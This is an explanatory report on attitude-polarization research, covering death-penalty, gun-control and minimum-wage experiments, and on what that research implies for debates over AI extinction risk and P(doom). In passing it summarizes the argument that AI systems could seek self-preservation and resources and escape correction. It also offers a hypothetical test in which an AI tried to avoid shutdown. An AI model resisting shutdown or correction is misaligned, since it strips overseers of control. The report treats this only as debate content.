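# Does hearing both sides of the AI extinction debate polarize an audience?

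## What it means for an audience to polarize

Social psychologists and political scientists have long studied what happens when people who disagree are given the same information. Some have concluded that these people move further apart, which they call attitude polarization. Others have looked for this effect and mostly not found it. The same question arises for the dispute over whether artificial intelligence could cause human extinction, since people often hear the warning and the rebuttal together. If one listener puts the chance of extinction at 5% and another puts it at 60%, do they end up closer together or further apart after hearing both sides in full?

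*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) reconstructs the main case for worry. The argument is that people cannot specify exactly what they want an AI system to do, and that almost any goal gives a system reason to preserve itself and gather resources. A system that can improve itself might then outthink humans, and by that point nobody could correct it. Critics reply that talk of extinction distracts from the harm AI does now, or that people will have chances to step in along the way. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) contains a well-known short version of the worry: "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside other ..."

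A listener can hold several opinions about AI extinction risk, and one can change without the others. P(doom) is a person's stated probability that AI will cause human extinction or a comparable permanent loss of human control. Agreement with the 2023 CAIS statement is a view about priorities. In Rethink Priorities' survey of Americans, *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI*, 36% of those who disagreed said other problems mattered more, and 23.4% said AI would not cause extinction. A debate could therefore double someone's P(doom) without changing whether they agree with the statement.

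### The patterns and their names

The table below uses invented numbers. Skeptics begin with an average P(doom) of 20% and worried listeners with 60%. In this simplified example, nobody's answers would have changed without the arguments.

| Pattern | What both groups hear | Skeptics | Worried listeners | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parallel updating | Case for worry only | 20 → 25 | 60 → 65 | 40 → 40 |
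| Simple resistance | Case for worry only | 20 → 20 | 60 → 60 | 40 → 40 |
| Backfire among skeptics | Case for worry only | 20 → 15 | 60 → 65 | 40 → 50 |
| Attitude polarization | Case and rebuttal | 20 → 15 | 60 → 65 | 40 → 50 |
| Convergence | Case and rebuttal | 20 → 27 | 60 → 53 | 40 → 26 |
| Biased assimilation with no change of opinion | Case and rebuttal | 20 → 20, rating the case 3/10 and the rebuttal 8/10 | 60 → 60, rating the case 8/10 and the rebuttal 3/10 | 40 → 40 |

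Biased assimilation means judging evidence as stronger when it agrees with one's prior, the opinion or probability one held beforehand. It describes how people rate arguments, which is separate from how their opinions change. A skeptic who rates the case for worry at 3 out of 10 may still raise their estimate of the probability of extinction from 20% to 22%. Guess and Coppock (2018), in *Does Counter-Attitudinal Information Cause Backlash?*, list biased assimilation among several mechanisms that theorists expect to produce polarization. But in an appendix to the published version, Guess and Coppock (2020) point out that the usual measure is only a correlation between people's initial attitudes and their ratings of the evidence, which doesn't show how much of the evidence they absorbed. Coppock (2021), in *Persuasion in Parallel*, goes further and argues that several theories of political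 reasoning wrongly equate disliking a message with failing to learn from it.

Attitude polarization means that people with opposing views end up further apart after receiving the same information. In the 1979 death penalty study that made the idea famous, Lord, Ross and Lepper predicted a narrower effect, in which the two sides move in opposite directions. The broader definition also covers an audience in which skeptics raise their estimate of extinction risk from 20% to 21% and worried listeners raise theirs from 60% to 70%. Both groups move in the same direction, but the gap between them grows by nine points.

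Where people start also matters. Kuhn and Lao (1996), in *Effects of Evidence on Attitudes*, reserve "genuine polarization" for a shift from a moderate position to a more extreme one. They prefer to call a shift from neutral to moderate "articulating a position". Both shifts spread an audience out, but only someone who already had a view can make the first. A person who says 50% because they have never thought about the subject may just be finding out what they think when they move.

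A backfire effect, sometimes called "backlash" or "boomerang", occurs when a person's view moves in the direction opposite to the message. Guess and Coppock define it using the answers a person would give after favorable information, after unfavorable information, and after no information. The effect occurs if favorable information makes the person's answer lower than it would have been with no information, or if unfavorable information makes it higher. Nobody can observe all three answers from one person, so researchers compare the average answers of randomly assigned groups.

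A group's average can move the right way even when some of its members backfire. If eight out of ten skeptics rise by five points and the other two fall by five, the average still rises by three. An average that moves the wrong way does show that some people backfired. Guess and Coppock also compare how widely answers spread in each group, but they treat that check as only partly informative, because answers also spread out when everyone moves the right way by different amounts.

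This definition is hard to apply to debates, because a message that contains both the case and the rebuttal has no single direction for a listener to move against. To detect backfire, an experimenter has to give some people only the case or only the rebuttal.

Simple resistance means that a listener's view doesn't change. Psychologists connect it with attitude strength, which Miller and Peterson, in *Theoretical and Empirical Implications of Attitude Strength*, define partly by an attitude's stability and resistance to change. Resistance is easy to confuse with cancellation. If the case for worry would raise a listener's P(doom) by eight points and the rebuttal would lower it by eight, a balanced debate leaves it unchanged, just as if the listener had ignored both speakers. Here too, researchers need groups that hear only one side to tell the two explanations apart.

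Parallel updating means that people with opposed priors move in the same direction, by similar amounts, after the same message. The two groups end about as far apart as they began, so their disagreement can remain lasting and even bitter. An observer who expected good arguments to produce agreement might mistake this for closed-mindedness, even though both groups responded to the message.

Partisan sorting occurs when opinions on an issue come to line up with party or ideology across a population. This can happen even if the overall balance of opinion stays the same. Suppose 50 of 100 Democrats and 50 of 100 Republicans are worried about AI, and some years later 70 of the Democrats and 30 of the Republicans are worried. The total is still 100, but party now helps predict whether someone is worried, which it didn't before.

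Arguments may not have caused any of this polarization. An elite cue, a signal from a party leader or other trusted figure about what people on one's own side believe, can also push Democrats and Republicans in opposite directions, so Coppock separates such group cues from persuasive information. Baxter-King, Coppock and colleagues (2025) make a similar distinction in *Endorsements vs. Information*, their study of public health appeals. The 2023 sentence does not fit neatly into either category. It offers no argument, and much of its force came from signatories such as the AI scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, so people who react to it may be reacting to the names.

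### The basic test, and why it needs a control group

Researchers can put the question of convergence or divergence into one equation:

post = a + b·prior + c·treatment + d·(treatment × prior)

Here *prior* is a person's answer before the event, *post* is their answer afterwards, and *treatment* is 1 for people who heard the debate and 0 for people who did not. When *treatment* is 0, the last two terms are zero and the equation only describes how first answers relate to second ones. When *treatment* is 1, the effect of the debate is c + d·prior, so d is the change in that effect for each extra point of prior belief.

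If d is above zero, the debate raised people who started high more than people who started low (or lowered them less), so the two ends of the audience finished further apart than they otherwise would have. If d is zero, everyone moved by the same amount. If d is below zero, the two ends came closer together.

Suppose the skeptics have a prior of 20 and the worried have a prior of 60. If c = −10 and d = 0.25, the debate lowers the skeptics by five points and raises the worried by five. If c = 10 and d = −0.25, it raises the skeptics by five points and lowers the worried by five, so the groups converge. If c = 0 and d = 0.25, the skeptics rise by five points and the worried by fifteen, so the groups diverge even though both move up. A positive d is therefore not enough to establish that anyone moved backwards, which requires looking at the total effect for each group.

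The size of d matters as well as its sign. Coppock gives the example of an argument that moves Democrats by three points and Republicans by five. The difference would be statistically significant in a large enough experiment, though hardly anyone in politics would care about it. A small experiment can miss a difference that matters, because estimating how an effect varies across people takes many more participants than estimating its average. A study of 100 people that finds no significant d therefore doesn't show that they moved in parallel.

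Comparing people's answers before and after a debate requires a control group because of regression to the mean. Any single answer reflects both a settled view and chance influences, such as a mood, a headline or a misread scale. People who give extreme first answers include a disproportionate number whose answers were pushed outward by chance, and the effect of chance is usually smaller the next time they answer. They then appear to have moderated even if nothing has happened to them.

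This noise is large in ordinary surveys. *Measuring change and stability in personal culture using panel data* examined 183 items from the General Social Survey, which interviewed the same Americans repeatedly between 2006 and 2014. Most of the change in their answers looked like short-term movement or measurement error. Most people have never had to state a probability of human extinction before, so their answers to that question are unlikely to be steadier.

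The illusion can reverse a conclusion. Suppose that, without hearing the debate, skeptics drift from 20 to 24 and the worried from 60 to 56, narrowing the gap between them from 40 points to 32. With the debate, skeptics go from 20 to 22 and the worried from 60 to 58, narrowing the gap to 36. An organizer who measured only the debate group would report that the debate brought people together. Compared with the control group, however, the debate lowered the skeptics by two points and raised the worried by two. This is attitude polarization, with b = 0.8 and d = +0.1 in the equation.

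A control group also helps researchers account for anything else that happened between the two surveys. This is useful because a new AI model or a resignation can lead the news in any week.

### Percentage points and log-odds

Whether two people have moved "by similar amounts" depends on the scale used. The natural scale for P(doom) is percentage points, and on that scale two people can diverge even if they gave an argument the same weight.

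The likelihood ratio of a piece of evidence is how much more probable the evidence is if a claim is true than if it is false. Under Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in light of evidence, a listener multiplies the odds on the claim by this ratio:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

Odds are the chance that something is true divided by the chance that it is false. The listener at 5% has odds of 5 to 95, or 1 to 19, and the listener at 60% has 60 to 40, or 1.5 to 1. If both judge that an argument for worry has a likelihood ratio of 2, their odds double to 2 to 19 and 3 to 1, or probabilities of about 9.5% and 75%.

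| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Skeptic's P(doom) | 5% | 9.5% |
| Worried listener's P(doom) | 60% | 75% |
| Gap in percentage points | 55 | 65.5 |
| Skeptic's log-odds | −2.94 | −2.25 |
| Worried listener's log-odds | 0.41 | 1.10 |
| Gap in log-odds | 3.35 | 3.35 |

The gap between the two listeners has grown by more than ten percentage points. The gap between their log-odds, which are the natural logarithms of the odds, hasn't changed, because doubling the odds adds the same 0.69 to everyone's log-odds. In the equation above, d is therefore about 0.19 when calculated from the percentages and zero when calculated from the log-odds.

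The distortion can also make views seem to converge. If the same two listeners hear only the rebuttal and apply a likelihood ratio of one half, they fall to about 2.6% and 42.9%, and the gap narrows from 55 points to about 40. If they hear both arguments and weigh them this way, they return to 5% and 60%. So when most of an audience starts below 50%, an analysis in percentage points tends to make warnings look polarizing and rebuttals look conciliatory, even when everyone is equally open-minded. Among people who start high, the warning looks conciliatory instead. Listeners at 60% and 95% who apply a ratio of 2 move to 75% and 97.4%, which narrows the gap between them.

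Log-odds have drawbacks too. Someone who answers 0% has no finite log-odds, and a move from 0.01% to 0.1% counts about as much as a move from 50% to 91%, even though the smaller move may only reflect which small number a person happens to pick. Percentage points may also be closer to what matters in practice. Someone at 75% will probably accept much larger sacrifices to slow AI than someone at 9.5%, and that difference did grow. Log-odds are better for judging whether listeners treated an argument alike, while percentage points are better for judging how far apart they now stand, so a study that reports only one can easily mislead readers about the other question.

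Agree-or-disagree scales have a cruder form of the same problem, because a person who already answers 7 on a seven-point scale cannot give a higher answer. Coppock notes that effects may differ on the measured scale even when they are equal on the underlying attitude.

Two listeners may also judge the likelihood ratio differently. Coppock imagines climate skeptics who think there is only a 1% chance that climate change is real. They also think scientists would report warming with 99% probability if it is real and 98% if it is not. A report of warming would therefore raise their belief only from 1% to 1.01%, which would look like resistance in a survey. Larger differences in how listeners interpret the evidence can move their beliefs further apart, which is why Benoît and Dubra (2016) argue in *A Theory of Rational Attitude Polarization* that polarization is compatible with an unbiased evaluation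 of evidence.

### Measured change and reported change

So far, change has meant the difference between people's answers to the same question before and after hearing the arguments, compared with the answers of people who heard nothing. Many polls and some well-known experiments instead ask people whether the information changed their minds. This method is inaccurate, and its errors look like polarization.

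*Asking About Attitude Change* (Graham and Coppock, 2021) begins with a 2017 poll about Roy Moore, a Republican candidate for the US Senate in Alabama whom several women had accused of sexual misconduct. Asked how the allegations affected their support, 29% of voters said they were now more likely to vote for him. Few of these people can have admired him more because of the accusations. They supported Moore, but the pollster had not asked whether they did, so they used this question to say so. Graham and Coppock use the term "response substitution" for cases like this, where people are asked how their opinion changed and instead report what their opinion is.

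Researchers asked people how each of ten pieces of information had changed their views, and compared the replies with randomized experiments on the same information. They did this separately for two parties, which gave 20 comparisons. In 12 of them, the self-reported change was in the opposite direction from the experimental result. Random guessing would have done about as well, so the replies were almost useless for telling which way people had moved.

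Graham and Coppock's tax example shows how people's own reports of change can suggest polarization that an experiment doesn't find. People read a list of provisions in the 2017 US tax law. The experiment found small effects on support in both parties, none of them distinguishable from zero. Yet according to the corrected figures in *Errata On Graham and Coppock (2021)*, 70.3% of Republicans said the list had made them more supportive of the law and none said less, while 57.7% of Democrats said less and 11.5% said more. Only 37 Republicans and 52 Democrats answered in this format, so the exact percentages deserve little weight. When Graham and Coppock let people state their level of support before asking about change, reports of change fell by about ten percentage points across the topics they tested, and the two parties' answers tended to look more alike.

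They recommend asking people for their current opinion and then for the opinion they would have held without the information. This format got the direction wrong in only 3 of the 20 comparisons, though the test slightly favored it because its estimates reused some of the answers that supplied the experimental benchmark. It still measures what people believe about their own opinions, and those beliefs can be wrong.

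Whether studies in this field find polarization has sometimes depended on how they measure it. *The Attitude Polarization Phenomenon* (Miller, McHoskey and colleagues, 1993) found polarization on capital punishment when people reported their own change, but none when their answers from before and after were compared. Before-and-after comparisons can also mislead, because regression to the mean pulls extreme answers inward and could hide a real divergence. The safest design is to ask the same question twice, both to people who hear the arguments in between and to people who do not.

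Pollsters can seldom use a control group, but they can repeat the same question over time. In a post on political polling, the statistician Thomas Lumley (2022) prefers this to asking people whether their opinion has changed. He adds that it helps less when the pollster has switched from telephone to online interviews between polls, since some of the apparent change may come from the switch.

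## The case that hearing both sides hardens opinions

Psychologists have long had reasons to doubt that debates bring the two halves of an audience closer together, as organizers usually hope. Barber (2012), in *Attitudinal Responses to Mixed Evidence*, traces the doubt to 1935, when the psychologist Robert Thouless found that people exposed to influences both for and against a religious belief tended to become surer of what they already thought. Ten years later, L. L. Thurstone compared opinions at different stages of political campaigns and found that they split into two opposed clusters as the campaigns neared their end. Neither finding isolates the effect of arguments, since voters also learn during a campaign which side their friends and leaders are on.

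Later researchers proposed that opinions harden because people accept evidence they like more or less at face value and look hard for flaws in the rest. If people treat a balanced set of evidence this way, each side comes away with new support for its own view and reasons to ignore the other side's evidence. This can happen without anyone being stupid or dishonest, and well-informed people may even be more prone to it because they are better at finding flaws.

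### The death penalty experiment

Lord, Ross and Lepper (1979), in *Biased Assimilation and Attitude Polarization*, began with a classroom survey of 151 Stanford undergraduates. According to Guess and Coppock, who later repeated the experiment, the survey asked students whether they favored the death penalty, whether they thought it deterred crime, and whether they thought the research supported their view. Lord and his colleagues then picked 48 students with strong and consistent answers. Half favored the death penalty and believed it deterred crime, while the other half opposed it and doubted that it did. Both groups thought the research supported them. The experiment left out anyone who was undecided or torn.

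Each student read about two fictitious studies, one finding that the death penalty deterred murder and the other finding that it did not. One study tracked murder rates over time, and the other compared states with and without the death penalty. The researchers varied which method went with which result, so a general preference for one method could not explain why a student preferred one result. They also varied the order of the studies.

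Students first saw a card that gave only a study's result, and rated how much it had changed their views on a scale from −8 to 8. A second card described the study's method and criticisms of it. Students rated how well the researchers had done the study and how convincing it was, wrote short explanations of their ratings, and then rated their change of view again. They then repeated these steps with the opposing study.

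Guess and Coppock's adapted materials illustrate the criticisms. In one study, researchers compare ten pairs of neighboring states and find more murders in the death penalty state in eight of them. Critics object that ten other pairs might have shown the opposite. The researchers reply that they have tried a different set and found the same pattern in seven of the ten. Readers can remember the objection or the reply, depending on whether they want to dismiss the study or like it.

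The students gave higher ratings to the study that supported their prior view. Supporters of the death penalty gave the study that favored deterrence an average of 1.5 for quality and the opposing study −1.6. Opponents rated both studies negatively, but they gave the study that favored deterrence −2.1 and the one that agreed with them −0.3.

The changes that students reported in their support for the death penalty are more surprising:

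| What students had just read | Supporters | Opponents |
|---|---|---|
| Result favoring deterrence, on its own | +1.3 | +0.4 |
| Details and criticisms of that study | +0.8 | −0.9 |
| Result against deterrence, on its own | −0.7 | −0.9 |
| Details and criticisms of that study | +0.7 | −0.8 |
| Both studies combined, after details and criticisms | +1.5 | −1.7 |

When students saw only a study's result, both supporters and opponents of the death penalty reported moving in the direction of the evidence. Even opponents moved slightly toward the death penalty after the result that favored it. But after students had read the details and criticisms of each study, supporters were more in favor and opponents more against, whatever the study had found.

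This is uncomfortable for anyone planning a debate, because debates consist largely of details, criticisms and replies. These figures suggest that a listener who would have moved somewhat toward the other side after hearing a bare statement of its case might not move at all after hearing people argue about it. But every number in the table is a student's own estimate of how much their views had changed, and all 48 students read both studies, so there was no control group.

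### How balanced arguments could push people apart

The psychologist Ziva Kunda gave the best-known account of why people might reason this way. Her 1990 article *The Case for Motivated Reasoning* distinguished between accuracy goals, which lead people to look for the correct answer, and directional goals, which lead them toward a particular answer they want. This report uses "motivated reasoning" to mean reasoning steered by a directional goal. Kunda thought people's beliefs were still limited by the need to build a case that seems reasonable to them. To build that case, they search their memories and the evidence for support for the answer they want.

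*Motivated Skepticism in the Evaluation of Political Beliefs*, by the political scientists Taber and Lodge (2006), turned this into a detailed prediction about political arguments. They suggest that a topic such as gun control brings up a feeling before a person has had time to think, and the feeling then guides the thinking. In their account, people mostly try to be fair and do not notice that their prior views influence them.

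Taber and Lodge tested the idea in two experiments with 126 and 136 students at Stony Brook University, using affirmative action and gun control as topics. In one task, students rated the strength of four arguments for a policy and four against it. The arguments came from campaigning organizations such as the National Rifle Association, and Taber and Lodge edited them to similar length and complexity. They told students to set their feelings aside and to expect to explain the controversy to others. These instructions should have encouraged accuracy, so any remaining bias is more striking.

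Even so, students generally rated arguments they agreed with as stronger, which Taber and Lodge call the prior attitude effect. The effect was clearest among students with strong views and among the third who scored highest on a test of political knowledge. In most comparisons, students with weak views or little knowledge showed little or no bias, although on gun control in the first experiment the least knowledgeable students were biased too.

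The second part of the mechanism is disconfirmation bias, a tendency to put more effort into attacking unwelcome arguments than into checking welcome ones. Sophisticated students and those with strong views spent 25 to 50% longer on arguments they disagreed with. For students as a whole, the difference was a second or two and fell just short of statistical significance. When students in the second experiment wrote down their thoughts, they listed more about the arguments they disagreed with, and nearly all of these thoughts were hostile. Edwards and Smith (1996), in *A Disconfirmation Bias in the Evaluation of Arguments*, had already found that people examined unwelcome arguments for longer, tried harder to refute them and judged them weaker.

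In a separate test of selective search, students saw a grid of 16 hidden arguments, labeled only by source, and could open eight. Sophisticated students picked sources on their own side about 70 to 75% of the time. Those who opposed stricter gun control opened, on average, six arguments from the National Rifle Association or the Republican Party and two from the other side. They did this despite instructions to view the information evenhandedly.

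To test whether all this had moved students apart, Taber and Lodge asked the same six questions before and after each task, rather than relying on students' own reports of change. They then calculated the slope relating the second answers to the first. A slope above 1 means that people finished further apart than they started. Among sophisticated students who rated the affirmative action arguments, the slope was 1.27, so two students who began ten points apart would typically end up almost thirteen points apart. Among students with weak views it was 1.02, statistically indistinguishable from no change. The students with the most biased ratings or searches polarized, while those with the least biased did not.

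Taber and Lodge's study is much better evidence than the 1979 study. Regression to the mean would push the slope below 1, so it cannot explain the result. However, Taber and Lodge had no group that answered the questions twice without reading arguments, and being asked to think about gun control might by itself make some people more extreme. The subgroups were also small, most with around 40 students, and the analysis counted some results as support at a looser significance threshold than the usual 5%.

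Far more data supports the finding that people are biased in how they judge information. *At Least Bias Is Bipartisan* (Ditto, Liu and colleagues, 2018) combined 51 experiments with more than 18,000 participants in the United States. In each experiment, people evaluated closely matched information that either suited or challenged their politics. They tended to judge information more favorably when it suited their politics, with an average correlation of 0.245, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. The correlation was almost the same for liberals (0.235) and conservatives (0.255).

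The meta-analysis supports only half of the argument, though. Ditto and colleagues excluded studies that measured only people's general attitudes after reading, because a change in attitude might be a reasonable response to the evidence. Their result therefore doesn't show whether people end up with more extreme opinions.

People may also diverge without rejecting any evidence. The Living Library, a research digest, summarizes a climate study in which strong believers in manmade warming changed their beliefs far more after unexpectedly bad news than after unexpectedly good news. People at the other end of the scale did the opposite. Suppose a believer raises an estimate of warming by two degrees after bad news and lowers it by one after good news, while a doubter raises it by one and lowers it by two. Both people adjust in the direction each piece of news supports, but their estimates end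 up two degrees further apart.

### Whether skill with numbers makes it worse

If people polarized only because they misunderstood the evidence, those best at understanding it should polarize least. In *Motivated numeracy and enlightened self-government*, Kahan, Peters and colleagues (2017) tested this with 1,111 American adults. They first measured numeracy, the ability and inclination to reason with numbers. Then they gave each person a small table of results from an invented study and asked what it showed.

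In some versions the study was about a skin cream. In the table, 223 patients who used the cream got better and 75 got worse, while 107 patients who did not use it got better and 21 got worse. The cream users did worse, since about 75% of them improved, compared with 84% of the others. Many people conclude that the cream works because 223 is the biggest number. Kahan and colleagues chose the numbers so that shortcuts like this would give the wrong answer. They also swapped the column labels for some participants, which reversed the correct answer.

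Other participants saw the same numbers presented as data on whether a ban on carrying concealed handguns had affected crime. Again, the correct answer favored the ban for some people and counted against it for others, depending on how the numbers were labeled.

Highly numerate people did much better than the rest on the skin cream problem. On the gun ban problem, answers split along political lines, and the split was larger among the most numerate. Kahan and colleagues argue that these people used their skill selectively. They were able to work through the table and find the better answer, but could stop at the quick one when it suited their politics.

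Kahan and colleagues call the underlying motive identity-protective cognition. One person's opinion about climate change has no noticeable effect on the climate, but someone with the wrong opinion can lose friends or standing in a community. So it can make sense for a person to believe what their group believes, even when the result is bad for everybody. The researchers add that this rarely happens, because very few factual questions become tied to group loyalty. Americans do not divide politically over whether antibiotics work, for instance.

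Later attempts to replicate the numeracy result have mostly failed. *No association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning* (Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand, 2023) tested a large, nationally representative sample of Americans on five contentious issues. People were more accurate when the correct answer suited their politics, even after the researchers accounted for participants' existing beliefs about the issue. But more numerate people were more accurate whether or not the answer suited their politics. *COVID-19 and Politically Motivated Reasoning* ran a similar test with 1,114 participants on topics such as masks and vaccines, and found no significant difference between Democrats and Republicans.

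Yu and Opfer (2024), in *Cognitive support for political partisans' understanding of policy data*, studied 1,000 adults and found no motivated numeracy when they grouped people by political identity, but did find it when they grouped them by their prior attitude to the issue. So the claim that clever people are especially prone to partisan distortion looks weak. This one study still supports a narrower claim, that people who already hold a view on the specific question may use their skill to defend it.

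### Corrections that backfired

The political scientists Brendan Nyhan and Jason Reifler reported a more dramatic effect in *When Corrections Fail* (2010), which Coppock lists among the studies that claim to have found backlash. They gave undergraduates mock news articles containing a misleading political claim. A randomly chosen group read a version that also included a correction.

One article suggested that Iraq had possessed weapons of mass destruction just before the American invasion of 2003, and the correction cited an official US report that had found no stockpiles. Nearly two-thirds of conservatives who saw the correction agreed that Iraq had had the weapons, compared with about a third of those who did not see it. Another correction, which disputed the claim that President George W. Bush's tax cuts had raised government revenue, also strengthened conservatives' belief in the claim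 by roughly the same amount. A correction of the claim that Bush had banned stem cell research did not backfire in the same way among liberals.

Nyhan and Reifler's experiment had a control group, which the death penalty experiment lacked. But when they tested the Iraq correction again in their second study, with different wording, it did not backfire among conservatives as a whole. Later researchers have mostly failed to find the backfire effect on other topics.

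The case for hardening does not depend on backfire, though backfire would make it much stronger. The supporters and opponents in Lord, Ross and Lepper's experiment could have grown further apart simply because each group gave more weight to the study it liked. Someone who finds the backfire evidence unconvincing still has to explain Taber and Lodge's findings.

### The first objections

Psychologists began to question the 1979 result long before the recent large experiments. Miller and colleagues found that polarization over the death penalty appeared only in people's own reports of change. According to Barber, participants gave their views on a scale from −50 to 50, and Miller's team classed anyone beyond 35 in either direction as extreme. These people showed the strongest bias in judging the arguments and generally reported becoming more extreme, but only the moderates' scores actually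 moved outward.

That result is nearly the opposite of what the hardening view predicts. The scale may partly explain it, since a person who starts at 45 can become only five points more extreme. Taber and Lodge use this problem to explain why earlier researchers failed to find polarization, and they combined six questions instead of relying on one because of it. They also complain that earlier studies used dry arguments that were unlikely to annoy anyone.

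The topic mattered too. Miller and colleagues found no polarization over affirmative action, even in people's own reports of change. They also found that people who said they had become more extreme did not go on to write stronger essays defending their views, so the hardening they reported may not have been much of a change.

Kuhn and Lao, in *Effects of Evidence on Attitudes*, found that some people moved from a moderate position to a more extreme one after reading mixed evidence, but they describe this as infrequent. Their data also suggest that people move because they think hard about the issue, whether or not they receive new evidence. If that is right, spending an evening writing about the death penalty could have much the same effect as listening to both sides, and the hardening view wrongly attributes to the arguments a change that comes from people's own thinking. Benoît and Dubra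 point out that Kuhn and Lao also found no sign that the strength of a person's opinion mattered.

In a 1997 experiment that Barber describes, Harton and Latané asked some people to read mixed evidence on social issues, some to think about the issues, some to do both, and some only to rate the issues again. They compared ratings from before and after. Reading mixed evidence made people more extreme and thinking alone did not, which is good evidence that the arguments themselves can polarize. But the effect was larger among people who had initially considered the issues less important, whom Taber and Lodge would expect to move least.

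A more recent study with a better baseline also casts doubt on the role of knowledge. Bardolph and Coulson (2018), in *The Role of Affective Involvement and Knowledge in Processing Mixed Evidence*, asked 141 students about animal testing and the death penalty, and gave each student three arguments for and three against just one of them. On the issue students hadn't read about, their answers moved toward the middle by about 17% of their starting distance from it. The researchers used this figure to correct for regression to the mean on the other issue.

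Students rated arguments for the side they already favored as stronger, as people usually do. Neither their knowledge of the topic nor their political sophistication predicted the size of this bias. Students tended to move toward the side whose arguments they were biased toward, but they also moved toward the side whose arguments earlier readers had rated as stronger. A good enough argument can therefore work against the bias, and the relative influence of the two will differ from one debate to the next.

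These studies solidly support the claim that people judge evidence by whether they like its conclusion. When researchers measure opinions directly, they sometimes find that this drives people further apart, but often they do not. They also disagree about who is most at risk of polarizing.

### What the view predicts for an AI debate

Benoît and Dubra describe an experiment by Scott Plous (1991) on nuclear deterrence, a topic closer to AI extinction than the death penalty is. Plous divided people by whether they thought deterrence made the United States safer. Everyone then read about a real incident in which a false alarm put American forces on heightened alert for three minutes before officials realized the mistake. Each group became more convinced of its original view, and people who said they were highly involved in the issue polarized the most. Supporters of deterrence could focus on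 the safeguards that had worked, while skeptics could focus on the system's failure.

Listeners can also interpret arguments about AI to fit their existing views. Suppose a speaker describes a laboratory test in which an AI system tried to avoid being shut down and the researchers caught it. A worried listener takes this as evidence that AI systems resist shutdown, while a skeptical listener takes it as evidence that testing works. When a skeptical speaker replies that people will have chances to step in, both listeners have another claim to criticize.

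On Taber and Lodge's account, though, this should happen only to listeners who have a view to defend and know enough to defend it. Two newcomers who put the chance of extinction at 20% and 40% might leave a debate with their estimates almost unchanged. A software engineer at 60% and an economist at 5%, who have each followed the subject for years, might leave at 66% and 3%. In the equation from the previous section, d would be near zero for the newcomers and clearly positive for the experts.

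If the pattern in the death penalty experiment is real, a short statement of each side's conclusion should harden opinions only slightly, and a long exchange of criticisms and replies should harden them more. The gap between the two sides should also keep growing after the event, once listeners can choose what to read next. The hardest test of this view would be to have well-informed people on opposite sides spend weeks answering each other's arguments. If this view is right, they should finish further apart than they began.

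## The case that people on both sides update in the same direction

The 1979 death penalty study had no control group. The political scientists Andrew Guess, Alexander Coppock, Thomas Wood and Ethan Porter have since run experiments that randomly assign people to see different information. They found that people on both sides usually move a little toward the evidence they see. Because both sides move in the same direction, they still disagree afterward.

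Coppock calls this persuasion in parallel and illustrates it with polls from 1998. In April, 32% of Democrats and 70% of Republicans believed that President Bill Clinton had had an affair with Monica Lewinsky. By the end of July, both figures had risen by 14 points, so the gap between the parties was still 38 points. But polls can't show what caused a change, so Coppock bases his argument on experiments.

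### Three experiments on divisive topics

Guess and Coppock ran experiments on gun control, the minimum wage and the death penalty. In each, they asked people for their views, gave each person randomly assigned information, and then asked again.

The gun control experiment used a nationally representative sample of 2,122 Americans in June 2016, soon after a mass shooting in Orlando, Florida. Some people saw graphs from an invented study in which states with stricter gun laws had fewer gun deaths and assaults. Others saw graphs showing the opposite, and a control group saw no graphs.

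In the minimum wage experiment, 1,169 people from Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, each watched two videos. They saw two videos in favor of a higher minimum wage, two against, one of each, or two placebo videos about mundane details of state wage laws. The video blogger John Green and the former labor secretary Robert Reich argued for a higher wage, and an actor and the economist Antony Davies argued against it.

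The death penalty experiment took 686 people, nearly all with clear and consistent views, and gave each of them two invented research reports. A report could find that the death penalty reduced crime, that it increased crime, or that there was no clear pattern. (The participant numbers for these last two experiments come from *Errata On Guess and Coppock (2020)*, which corrects eight slips in the published article and leaves its conclusions alone.)

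The table shows the estimated effects on people who initially opposed or supported each policy. The estimates are adjusted for people's background and, in the last two experiments, their earlier answers. The wage figures compare people who saw two videos on one side with people who saw one on each side. The death penalty figures are per report.

| Question | Information | Opponents | Supporters |
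|---|---|---|---|
| Supports stricter gun laws | For | +2 points | +1 point |
| | Against | −3 points | −7 points |
| Index of gun policy views | For | +0.05 | +0.04 |
| | Against | −0.003 | +0.04 |
| Preferred minimum wage | For | +$0.60 | +$1.40 |
| | Against | −$0.70 | −$1.70 |
| Favors raising the wage (1 to 7) | For | +0.77 | +0.35 |
| | Against | −0.13 | −0.48 |
| Favors the death penalty (1 to 7) | For | +0.07 | +0.01 |
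| | Against | −0.04 | −0.33 |
| Thinks it reduces crime (1 to 7) | For | +0.31 | +0.12 |
| | Against | −0.20 | −0.36 |

Of the 24 estimates, 23 point in the direction of the information, and the one exception is too small to distinguish from zero, so none is clear evidence of a backfire. Eleven are statistically significant at the 5% level. Guess and Coppock calculate that a split as lopsided as 23 to 1 would almost never happen by chance. Their calculation somewhat overstates how unlikely the split is, because it treats the estimates as 24 separate trials even though the same people answered both questions in each experiment.

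The evidence is much less clear on whether people moved by similar amounts. Supporters of a higher minimum wage changed their preferred figure more than twice as much as opponents did, in both directions. Two videos in favor therefore widened the gap between the groups by 80 cents, and two videos against narrowed it by a dollar. On the seven-point question, the videos in favor moved opponents more, probably in part because supporters already averaged above 6 and had little room to rise. Opponents of the death penalty barely changed their support for it. But on whether it reduces crime, going from two reports against to two reports in favor moved each group by about one point out of seven.

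One minimum wage result may count against this view. People who watched Reich and Davies, and so heard both sides, gave more widely scattered answers than people who watched the placebo videos. A polarizing debate would scatter answers this way, but so would a debate that moved everyone in the same direction by different amounts.

### Repeating the 1979 study

Part of the death penalty experiment replicated the original 1979 study. Guess and Coppock borrowed the original materials from Kuhn and Lao, who had repeated the study in the 1990s. They kept the wording and the order of the steps, and they still varied which research method went with which result. They moved the dates of the fictitious research from 1977 to 2012, redrew the graphs, and ran the study online, where people gave their ratings with sliders. The important change was adding five other combinations of reports. Everyone in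 1979 read one report on each side, but this time only 118 people did, so the researchers could compare them with people who read other combinations.

The 118 people responded like the Stanford students. On a scale from −8 to 8, supporters of the death penalty rated the quality of the report that favored deterrence at 4.0 and the opposing report at 0.8. Opponents rated them at −0.6 and 2.3. After both reports, supporters said they had moved 2.6 points toward the death penalty, and opponents said they had moved 3.1 points away from it. These reported changes were larger than in 1979, perhaps because of the sliders.

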